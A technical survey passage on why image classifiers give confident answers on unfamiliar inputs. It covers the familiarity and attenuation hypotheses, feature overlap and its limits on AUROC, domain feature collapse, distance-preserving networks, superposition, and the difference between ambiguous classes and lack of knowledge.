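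### The familiarity hypothesis

Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022. It states that detectors that use the logits work mainly by registering that familiar features are absent, and hardly at all by registering that new ones are present. An unfamiliar image would then get low confidence because it lacks the usual patterns, even if the classifier detects nothing new in it.

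The simplest evidence comes from a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. On average, pictures from the six known classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while pictures from the other four activated about six.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer traced the lower logits to particular features. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. To find the features that depend on the object and not its background, they blurred the object in each photograph of a familiar kind and recorded which activations changed. Then, for each photograph of a held-out kind, they compared every feature's contribution to the highest logit with its average contribution for that class.

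In the photograph with the lowest winning logit, the contributions fell short by 7.5 in total, and 6.2 of this came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. Across all 857 held-out photographs, the same group of features explained nearly all the variation in the winning logit. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, though the detector was weak, with an AUROC of 67%.

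They also tested three predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Hiding the object makes a familiar image look unfamiliar | AUROC fell from 67% to 54% when they blurred the objects in familiar images |
| Training on extra classes improves detection | AUROC rose from 76% to 89% when they added 80 classes to the 10 known ones |
| The winning logit beats a distance score that gives every class the same feature weighting | AUROC was 88% for the logit and 60% for the distance, with six known CIFAR-10 classes |

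Many other accounts would also explain the first result, since a photograph with a heavily blurred object is unusual. The second fits the hypothesis because more classes require more specialised features, which a novel object is less likely to activate. But the extra classes may also have helped the network represent novel objects. Against this, novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones after the extra training. The third result doesn't hold in general, since the feature-rarity score of Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues beat softmax entropy on house numbers.

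Novel features can help detect unfamiliar inputs if a method measures them directly. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) describes a detector that treats rockets as normal and should flag everything else. A score based only on familiar features misses many aeroplanes because the network gives them features close to those of rockets. Sivaprasad and Fritz used a network whose computation on any given image reduces to a single linear formula. They compared the formula's coefficients with the image, and a low cosine between the two meant that the network had left much of the image unexplained. Adding this measure to a familiarity score cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

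### The attenuation hypothesis

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that the logits mostly reflect familiar features but attribute this to the last layer. A feature that matters for some classes has a weight near zero for most others. When the network picks a class, the small weights for that class suppress all the features the class doesn't use, including any that an unfamiliar image activates in an unusual way. Under this attenuation hypothesis, the features contain evidence that the image is unfamiliar, but the last layer discards it. The remedy would be to read the features directly, whereas the familiarity hypothesis suggests training better ones.

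The geometry supports part of this. In a classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the probabilities depend on only nine independent differences between logits, so the features can change in at least 503 independent directions without changing any probability. In the three-class model, features of length 1.2 that point exactly along one class direction give a confidence of 0.75. Adding a component of length 1.6 perpendicular to all the class directions increases the length to 2 and lowers the best cosine to 0.6. The features are now very unlike those of a training example, but the confidence is still 0.75.

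A feature that has no weight in the winning class's logit may still raise another class's logit. Softmax confidence then falls, even though the winning logit doesn't. Attenuation is therefore a bigger problem for scores that use only the winning logit.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with one ImageNet class. They compared 40 familiar images of it with the 40 unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average winning logit was 8.96 for the familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones. Their own score, also called COSTARR, separated the groups better, with averages of 0.65 and 0.37. To compute it, they combine an image's features and the products of each feature and its weight into one vector, measure the cosine similarity between that vector and the average vector for the predicted class, and multiply the similarity by the winning logit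 after rescaling both.

On NINCO, a collection checked for overlap with ImageNet's classes, this score had an AUROC of 82% for a ResNet-50, compared with 77% for softmax confidence. For Hiera-H, a recent transformer, the figures were 91% and 84%.

It is less clear that attenuation explains the gain. If it did, scores that use the features before weighting should do clearly better than scores that use only the weighted products. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared such versions using a measure that combines accuracy on known classes with rejection of unknown ones. For Hiera-H on NINCO, the features alone scored 0.809 and the products alone 0.807. ResNet-50 had a large gap, 0.681 against 0.365, but these versions also used their own score to choose the class, so poor classification may explain part of the gap. The experiments show that the features hold useful information beyond the winning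 logit, but they don't establish that small weights are the main reason this information gets lost.

Some information is lost before the last layer. Many convolutional networks compute each final-layer feature by averaging a filter's responses over all positions in the image. On a 7 by 7 grid, a response of 49 in one position and zero elsewhere gives the same average as a response of 1 everywhere. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the maximum and variance of these responses help distinguish unfamiliar images, and adds them to the features. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) finds signs of unfamiliarity in the intermediate layers of pretrained networks. It reports that using selected layers improved detection by up to 10% on very different images and by more than 7% on similar ones, compared with the best earlier methods that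 need no extra training.

### Running the test

The test compares held-out familiar images with real images that belong to none of the classes. For each image, it measures the length of the feature vector and that vector's highest cosine with any class's weight vector, after subtracting the average training features from the image's features and the average weight vector from each class's weights.

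Subtracting the average features matters because ReLU features are never negative. Suppose a network has three classes and one feature that responds to each. An image of the first class has features (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with evenly spaced class weights is only 0.82. After you subtract the average features, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the cosine is 1. The subtraction doesn't change the network's probabilities if you add the dot product of the average features and each class's weights to that class's constant. If the new constants differ a lot between classes, the confidence depends on them as well as on length and angle.

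The next step is to compute an AUROC for each number separately, treating a shorter feature vector or a lower cosine as a sign of unfamiliarity. Lengths can differ between classes, so the comparison also needs repeating within each predicted class.

| Length of unfamiliar features | Best cosine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Lower | The images activate the features weakly and in unusual combinations, so softmax confidence should rank them well |
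| Similar or longer | Lower | The images activate the features strongly but in unusual combinations, so the cosine may rank them better than confidence does |
| Much longer | Similar | Softmax extrapolation |
| Similar | Similar | The images contain strong familiar features, and their features may overlap with those of a known class |

An AUROC below 50% for length means that unfamiliar images tend to have longer features than familiar ones, which does happen. Pearce and colleagues found shorter features for unfamiliar images in their ResNet-18 networks, but Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed conflicting reports and concluded that there is no consistent pattern. Some network designs also allow little difference in length. ConvNeXt, for example, applies layer normalisation just before the last layer, which gives every input's features the same length apart from the effect of a learned rescaling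 of each feature.

The angle looks more dependable in large networks. PostMax, an earlier method from the same research group, divides the winning logit by the length of the features, which leaves mostly the cosine of the angle. Rabinowitz and colleagues report results for five networks on four collections of unfamiliar inputs. PostMax had a higher AUROC than the undivided logit in 19 of the 20 combinations and a slightly lower one for ResNet-50 on NINCO.

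Rescaling all the centred features to the same length and recomputing the softmax confidence shows how much a particular classifier relies on length. If AUROC drops, the differences in length were helping, and if it rises, they were obscuring a signal in the angles.

### When unfamiliar inputs contain strong familiar features

Low activation suggests that an input is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar inputs can also produce high activation. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel categories that resemble the training categories so closely that classifiers confuse them with high confidence. A new breed of dog, for example, has fur, ears and a muzzle, so it may activate the dog features as strongly as any breed in the training set. Dietterich and Guyer also found that in the held-out photographs with the highest winning logits, the familiar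 object features contributed more than they did on average for the predicted class.

A person may not be able to see the resemblance. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, then showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently mapped the digits to the features of ankle boots, with high confidence. The researchers classify this as feature overlap, not extrapolation.

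An image can also contain both a familiar object and a novel one. Suppose a dog is next to an unknown machine, and the dog alone produces features of length 6 that point exactly along the dog class in the three-class model. If the machine activates no learned feature, the length, cosine and confidence all stay the same, so the test can't detect it. If the machine adds a component of length 3, perpendicular to all the class directions, the length rises to 6.7 and the confidence stays at 0.9998, but the cosine drops to 0.89, which is a warning sign. Where such scenes are common, Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately.

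Manufacturing defects pose a similar problem because a scratched part has almost all the features of an intact one. Sivaprasad and Fritz detect them by looking for unexplained content in the pixels, where a scratch is still visible.

A match in both length and best cosine doesn't prove overlap. A network may have 512 features or more, and two inputs with the same length and best cosine can still be far apart in directions that neither measures. The next step is therefore to compare the full feature vectors with the training clusters.

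## Checking whether familiar and unfamiliar inputs share the same features

If an unfamiliar image's whole feature vector matches those of training images, feature overlap is the cause of the confident wrong answer, and the remedies for softmax extrapolation don't help. For example, a density score can reject an image because its features lie outside the training clusters, even when softmax confidence is high, so it can't reject an image whose features lie in the middle of a cluster.

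### How different images reach the same point

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from trucks. Detecting fur and wheels is enough for this. The training loss depends only on cats and trucks, so a feature that separates cats from dogs wouldn't lower it.

Take a simplified network that receives three measurements, keeps two of them as features, and multiplies each feature by 5 to get the logits for cat and truck:

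| | Fur | Wheels | Muzzle length | Features | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | (1, 0) | 99.3% cat |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | (1, 0) | 99.3% cat |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 99.3% truck |

The cat and the dog have the same features, so any score computed from the features is the same for both, including softmax confidence, entropy, density scores and distances to class centres. A higher temperature would lower both confidences equally.

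Real layers lose differences between inputs in two main ways. A weighted sum removes any difference orthogonal to its weights, as with muzzle length here. ReLU turns every negative value into 0, so two inputs to it that differ only in their negative values, such as −1 and −5, come out identical.

### A limit on every score

In practice, some dogs have features like those of cats and others don't, so the two distributions of features partly overlap. The total variation distance t measures how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same region of feature space. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

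Each distribution can then be written as a mixture of two parts, a shared part with weight 1 − t and a remainder with weight t. Draw one familiar and one unfamiliar image at random. With probability (1 − t)², both come from the shared part, where no score can rank them correctly more than half the time. At best, a score ranks every other pair correctly, so

AUROC ≤ (1 − t)²/2 + 1 − (1 − t)² = 1/2 + t − t²/2

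FPR@95 has a similar limit. Any region that contains a given share of the familiar images must contain at least that share minus t of the unfamiliar ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images therefore accepts at least 95% − t of unfamiliar ones.

| t | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 5% |

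Later layers can't increase t. Any region of a later layer's outputs corresponds to the set of earlier activations that the layer maps into it, and the region and the set have the same probability for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Any difference in the later layer was therefore already present in the earlier one. Later layers can reduce t, though, by giving the same activations to inputs that earlier layers kept separate.

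The limits also let us calculate a minimum value of t from a measured AUROC. If a score has an AUROC of A, then t is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), so an AUROC of 90% means that t is at least 0.55. A low AUROC doesn't prove that t is small, because the score may not depend on the directions in which the images differ.

### Cats, trucks and an unexpected dog

Li, Lu and colleagues ran a close equivalent of the simplified example. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested whether its features could reveal dogs as unfamiliar. Their score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the training features in each direction:

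distance² = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the training features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, and a plot showed that the dog features overlapped the cat features.

Neither observation proves that the network had lost the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.537 only implies that t is at least 0.04, and a plot shows only two or three directions out of hundreds. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all directions, so irrelevant variation in most of them can hide a real difference in a few. Li, Lu and colleagues distinguished overlapping features from a poor choice of distance in ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier on labelled features from familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For the small network, overlap is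 the most natural explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out a poor choice of distance.

Unfamiliar images can share features with familiar ones without looking like them. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs could be confident about an airplane if the airplane happened to produce the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Training on one kind of image

When a classifier is trained only on tissue slides, a broader range of unfamiliar inputs may share features with the familiar ones. Every training image looks like a microscope slide, so that look doesn't help to tell one tissue from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training therefore removes it from the features, so the classifier can mistake photographs and handwritten digits for tissue.

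Their theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero when the two are independent. They divide an image x into domain features x_d, which identify the kind of image, and class features x_y. The theorem assumes that:

- x_d and x_y are independent;
- x_y alone determines the label y of every training image;
- all the training images come from one domain;
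- the network's features z are a fixed function of the image and keep all the information about the label;
- among all such features, training finds those that minimise the information bottleneck loss, I(x; z) − β · I(z; y), where β is a constant.

The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning the features contain no information about the domain.

A short argument gives the same result. Features that keep all the information about the label have the same I(z; y), so only I(x; z) can still fall. It is lowest when z contains only the label. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so z must be independent of x_d too.

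Ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions. Cross-entropy rewards information about the label but doesn't penalise other information. If each of n training images has a different feature vector, then I(x; z) over the training set is log₂ n bits, however tightly the vectors cluster. Under the theorem's conditions, all images of a class would have identical features, but even the network Rupa trained for 600 epochs kept some spread within its classes. Independence is also doubtful, because a stain's colour can depend on the tissue. Yang and colleagues accept that large networks may not compress this far.

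The theorem also doesn't fully explain the failure, because the bottleneck loss is an average over training images. A network could ignore every variation in colour among the slides and still respond to a bright blue that no slide contains. Its features would then carry no domain information on the training set but would still separate a photograph of the sky from tissue.

To cover partial compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates information to errors. If half of the test images come from another domain, the error rate e of any domain detector that uses z satisfies

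−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z)

where d is the domain and the information is now measured over the mixture of both kinds of image. If the features hold 0.1 bits about the domain, the detector is wrong at least 32% of the time. Like the AUROC limit, this lets good detection prove that the information is present, but poor detection doesn't prove that it's missing.

### What narrow training does in practice

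Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on eleven narrow datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to use as new classes from the same domain. For inputs from other domains, they used eight collections, such as digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. They repeated each experiment five times with different held-out classes.

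These are the false acceptance rates for colon tissue. The first two rows use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on tissue. The last row uses DINOv2, a pretrained Vision Transformer, with no further training. The nearest-neighbour score is based on how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images.

| FPR@95 | New tissue classes | Digits | Textures | Chest X-rays | Average, eight other domains |
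|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 38.2% | 96.1% | 3.3% | 53.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 17.8% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, untouched DINOv2 | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 53% for MNIST digits, but the detailed results show 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as the average across all eight collections.

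Lost features account for less than half of that 53%, since the second row uses the same fine-tuned network as the first and averages only 13.2%. On textures, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 17.8% of the images, so by the limit on FPR@95, t was at least 0.77. Softmax confidence accepted 96.1% of the same images because the last layer and the softmax turned their features into high confidence, even though those features differed from the familiar ones.

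The averages over ten of the datasets give better evidence that fine-tuning harms the features themselves:

| Features and score | FPR@95, new classes in the same domain | FPR@95, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Untouched DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |

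Comparing 38.9% with 0.9% exaggerates the effect, because the network, its pretraining and the score all differ. The last two rows start from the same pretrained network and use the same kind of score, so they differ mainly in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised false acceptances of other-domain inputs from 0.9% to 25.4%, but lowered false acceptances of new classes from 79.7% to 61.9%, because general-purpose features don't separate one tissue type or yoga pose from another very sharply.

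This is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' finding that pretrained and fine-tuned networks have less overlap than networks without pretraining. Fine-tuning can remove some of what pretraining supplied and still leave more than training from scratch would produce.

Yang and colleagues combine both sets of features in a two-stage filter. The first stage rejects an image if its DINOv2 features lie further from their neighbours than those of 99% of the training images. The second applies a nearest-neighbour score to the fine-tuned features of the remaining images. With the fine-tuned ResNet-50, this filter cut the false acceptance rate to 2.5% for images from other domains and left it at 64.3% for images of new classes.

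The filter worked poorly on the eleventh dataset, which contains rocks. Unusual images in that dataset, such as one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold so high that the system accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Setting the threshold to accept only 98% of the training images reduced that share to 27.9%.

A network can also fail to learn features that would have helped with its own task. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find prostate tumours in infrared images and in ordinary stained slides of the same tissue. The infrared classifiers relied almost entirely on the spectrum, the infrared counterpart of colour. Retraining them on images with all spatial detail removed lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for the stained-slide classifiers.

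The infrared classifiers also had a higher ECE, 0.16 against 0.11, and eleven scores for detecting lack of knowledge all worked less well on them. Oh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the infrared features barely change when the shape of glands changes, which would be a form of overlap. Overfitting could explain the higher ECE just as well. The infrared classifiers lost 11.2 points of accuracy between training and test images and the others lost 6.2, a difference of 5 points, which is the same as the difference in ECE.

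### Networks that preserve distances

If training merges different inputs, one remedy is to forbid the merging. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, state the requirement as a two-sided inequality. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart in feature space, which rules out exact overlap. The upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in the features.

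Spectral normalisation enforces this in networks with residual connections, where each layer adds its result to its own input, so that an input x produces the output x + g(x). It rescales the weights in g to limit their largest singular value, which is the most they can stretch a vector. If this keeps g from stretching the difference between any two inputs by more than a factor c, inputs at distance D have outputs between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart, so different inputs can't have the same output when c is less than 1.

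The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. If c is 1 or more, the argument gives no lower limit. The inequality also can't hold for every input when a network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, because any continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions must give some different inputs the same output. At best, it holds for the kinds of image that occur in practice.

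For networks without residual connections, Venkataramanan and Denzler add a penalty whenever the smallest singular value of a layer's weights falls below one limit or the largest rises above another. They combine the penalty with activation functions such as leaky ReLU, because ordinary ReLU would give some different inputs the same output whatever the weights were.

A two-sided gradient penalty applies to the network as a whole. It grows when the output changes too quickly or too slowly as the input image changes, as measured by the gradient with respect to the input. It slows training because each update must differentiate that gradient again.

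Three well-known methods pair one of these constraints with a score that should rise far from the training data:

| Method | Constraint | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | Distance to the nearest class centre |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | Output of a Gaussian process, a last layer that grows less certain away from the training features |
| DDU, the method of Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues | Spectral normalisation | Density of the features under one Gaussian per class |

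Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared all three with an ordinary network. "Near" images show classes that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" images are more clearly different:

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| DUQ | 85.7% | 90.2% | | |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
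| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

Only DDU improved on the ordinary network. On ImageNet it gained about 2 points on far images but lost almost 10 on near ones, where overlap should be most common. Its gains may come from the density score rather than the constraint, since SNGP also uses spectral normalisation and did worse than the ordinary network in every column.

However, the benchmark isn't a clean test of distance preservation. Hofman and colleagues set SNGP's limit on the largest singular value at 6, which is far too loose to guarantee that inputs stay apart. They also started the ImageNet networks from ordinary pretrained weights, which may already have merged some inputs.

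Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the same methods on altered images that kept their labels. They measured how well each score ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. They call this calibration, although it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 67.3% for DDU, 77.3% for DUQ and 78.2% for the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax. SNGP reached 83.3% and an ensemble 85.0%. On simulated street scenes with changing light and weather, DDU scored 46.7%, worse than guessing, while the ordinary softmax scored 85.4%.

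These results are a good reason not to use feature density alone to catch errors on familiar classes. They are weaker evidence about feature overlap, because an image can have unusual features and still get the right label. Postels and colleagues make the related point that features contain information irrelevant to whether an answer is correct.

Postels and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST with different strengths of the distance-preserving constraint and tested them on rotated digits. If preserving distances improved the scores, a stronger constraint should have helped. For DUQ, stronger constraints tended to go with worse performance (a correlation of −0.83). The correlations for SNGP and DDU were weaker, and the paper reports no strong correlation between the constraint's strength and the detection of unfamiliar images either. A different method, which trains a decoder to reconstruct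 the image from the features, had a correlation of 0.76.

They suspect that the problem comes from measuring distance between images pixel by pixel. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts by one pixel, every pixel flips between black and white. The distance between the two images is the largest possible, yet they look the same. Photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose against the same background may also be closer in pixel distance than two photographs of the same cat. A network can therefore satisfy the inequality and still place the dog closer to some cats than those cats are to other cats.

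### Interference between stored features

Overlap may also arise from the way networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more patterns than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the cost. Suppose pattern i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, so that the activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off pattern j then gives

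vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The extra sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary images because few patterns are present at once. But an unusual combination of patterns can make it large enough that an absent pattern appears present.

Activations can overlap exactly, for example when a network stores three patterns in two dimensions, at 120° to one another. The three directions add up to zero, so an image that contains all three patterns at equal strength has the same activations as an image that contains none of them.

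The evidence so far comes from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to make a network fail. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to pick the largest of several sums while passing the information through a narrow layer. They used the directions the networks learned to calculate which change to the input should do the most damage. An optimisation algorithm independently found attacks that closely matched these predictions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks also transferred better between networks with similar arrangements of directions, with success rates rising from 5% to 98%. The predicted structure also appeared in attacks on Vision Transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier.

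Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into the 20 numbers and generally became easier to attack.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so in a ResNet-18 they could test only the reverse effect, whether training against attacks changes superposition. This training made the activations easier to reconstruct as combinations of a few directions from a long list, which they interpret as less superposition.

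These experiments don't establish that interference causes high confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images. An attacker can choose changes whose interference all adds up, but nothing aligns the interference in an ordinary image. Suppose 100 patterns are present, each with a strength of 1, and each interferes with the same other pattern by 0.1. The total interference is 10 if every contribution has the same sign, but only about 1 if the signs are random, because most of the contributions cancel. A direct test would vary superposition in toy classifiers and measure their confidence on unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimised.

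### Running the test

The test compares the features of training images, held-out familiar images and unfamiliar images. It measures the distance in feature space from each held-out or unfamiliar image to its nearest neighbours among the training images. Yang and colleagues use 50 neighbours, which makes the result less sensitive to one odd training image. The familiar images must be held out because the network has fitted the training images, which makes the features of those images cluster more tightly.

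The next step is to compute the AUROC of this distance, first for all the unfamiliar images and then for only those that received high softmax confidence. The second AUROC is more useful for diagnosis because it covers the images that a confidence threshold would accept. For that AUROC, the unfamiliar images should be compared with familiar images in the same predicted class, since some classes form looser clusters than others.

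If the distances separate the groups, the features preserve the difference and the fault is in how the network converts them into confidence. If they don't, the next step is to repeat the measurement with an earlier layer and with another network's features. Pearce and colleagues describe early layers as generic and later ones as specialised for the training classes, so a difference that is lost by the final layer may still be present in the middle layers.

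| Final-layer distances | Earlier-layer distances | Another network's distances | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the groups | | | The features differ, so a density or neighbour score should help |
| Don't separate them | Separate them | | Later layers merged the images |
| Don't separate them | Don't separate them | Separate them | The network never developed useful features for the difference, or irrelevant variation hides it |
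| Don't separate them | Don't separate them | Don't separate them | The images may be very similar, or may belong to a known class after all |

The other network should have broader training than the classifier, because a second classifier trained on the same labels may have learned much the same features and lost the same differences. Even DINOv2 can miss a difference between closely related classes, as it did with the new tissue classes.

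A failed distance score doesn't prove that familiar and unfamiliar features overlap, so the second and third rows need one more check. A small classifier can be trained to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using only the final-layer features, then tested on held-out images. An AUROC of 98% would prove that t is at least 0.8, so the features would still hold most of the difference and the fault would lie with the distance score. An AUROC near 50% would make overlap the likely explanation, provided the classifier had plenty of training images and was flexible enough to find curved boundaries. This classifier is useful for diagnosis but not as a general detector, because it is trained on examples of the unfamiliar images it is meant to detect.

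If later layers merged the images, a score that uses the earlier layer may be enough. If only the other network separates them, its features can serve as a first filter, or the classifier needs retraining with classes that the missing difference helps tell apart. If dogs were added as a labelled class, measuring muzzles would help the cat-and-truck network classify its training images, but the features it learned wouldn't necessarily be useful for foxes.

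## Separating ambiguous classes from lack of knowledge

An unfamiliar image can get the same softmax confidence as a familiar one, even if its features are unlike those of any training image. This happens because softmax confidence doesn't separate which known class fits the image from whether the network has learned anything about this kind of image. If a digit classifier gives a probability of 0.5 each to the digits 1 and 7, the input may be an ambiguous pen stroke or a picture of a shirt that happens to activate the features of both digits.

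Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to show the difference. The dataset adds ambiguous digits, each with several plausible labels, to the ordinary MNIST digits. Softmax entropy was low on clear digits and high on ambiguous ones, as it should be. On pictures of clothing, which were unlike the training data, it could take any value, and it could vary widely for the same picture between networks trained on the same data.

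A density score had the opposite strengths. In a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation, clothing had lower feature density than digits, with no overlap, but the score couldn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones. As the researchers trained on larger portions of Dirty-MNIST, density rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same. This fits the definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty, because more training data reduces uncertainty from lack of knowledge but not from ambiguous classes.

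### How ambiguous images hide unfamiliar ones

Suppose a share a of the familiar images are ambiguous. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is then a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − a) · AUROC_clear + a · AUROC_ambiguous

The overall AUROC is a weighted average of two AUROCs. The first compares the unfamiliar images with only the clear familiar ones, and the second compares them with only the ambiguous familiar ones. The weights are the shares of familiar images that are clear and ambiguous. If the first AUROC is 90%, the second is 60%, and a fifth of the familiar images are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 84%.

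The effect on FPR@95 can be larger. Suppose every clear image has a confidence above 0.9, but a tenth of the familiar images fit two classes and have confidences near 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must accept half of these ambiguous ones, so it must be about 0.5. It then also accepts an unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.6, even though every clear image has a higher confidence.

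Li, Lu and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several classes. They used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-OOD. The networks' predictions were much less certain for photographs with several valid labels than for other familiar images. The AUROC for separating these multi-label photographs from the unfamiliar images was only about 0.6.

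These photographs may be perfectly clear. The low confidence comes from allowing only one label per image, so a classifier that gives each class an independent probability would avoid it. Independent probabilities would not help with a pen stroke that could be a 1 or a 7.

The reverse error occurs when the network strongly favors one class for an unfamiliar image. On the striped patterns in Textures, the distribution of uncertainty was indistinguishable from that on familiar ImageNet photographs. Every score computed from the logits did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart, in both Vision Transformers and ResNets. Stripes may activate features that the networks learned from classes such as zebras, but the experiment didn't test this.

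Li, Lu and colleagues reproduced the error in a LeNet trained only on cars and trucks. The network classified many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. The dogs were clearly visible, so ambiguous images can't explain the result. The network's confidence reflected only which of its two classes fitted better, so no score based on that confidence could reveal that neither fitted.

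### Confidence where classes overlap

A network can also be too confident about familiar images that are ambiguous. Suppose half the people who see a certain kind of blurry picture call it a cat and half call it a dog, but each training image carries only one of these labels. A large network can fit every label, so it learns to assign a high probability to "cat" for some of these pictures and to "dog" for others, when it should give each class 0.5.

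Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that temperature scaling can't repair this when there are many classes. Their theorem assumes that:

- the classes are about equally common, and a constant fraction of them overlap with a few others;
- the network classifies every training image correctly, with a lead greater than log k, where k is the number of classes;
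- the logits of the losing classes are all within a constant of one another;
- the logit of the labelled class changes little close to a training image.

Even if the engineer chooses the temperature using the true class probabilities, the remaining error is at least proportional to the amount of overlap times log k.

An example with ten classes shows why. Take an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and suppose the nearest training image carries the label "cat". The network gives cat a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0:

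| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Each other class | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 5.00 |
| 4.55 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 1.79 |
| Very high | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.30 |
| Correct probabilities | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

No temperature can raise dog above 10%, because its logit equals those of eight unrelated classes. Even at the best temperature, the loss is 1.10 higher than it would be with the correct probabilities, or 3.45 higher with a thousand classes. ECE would not reveal the problem at this temperature, because cat gets the correct confidence of 50%.

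If the network had given dog a logit of 9, a temperature of 1.7 would have produced probabilities of 63% for cat and 35% for dog, with a loss of 0.75, close to the lowest possible. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the losing logits being nearly equal. Chidambaram and Ge support the assumption that the top logit is far above the others with measurements from a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet. Its average top logit on CIFAR-10 training images was 14.6, against 0.4 for the runner-up. These averages don't show whether the runner-up was usually the class that overlapped with the correct one.

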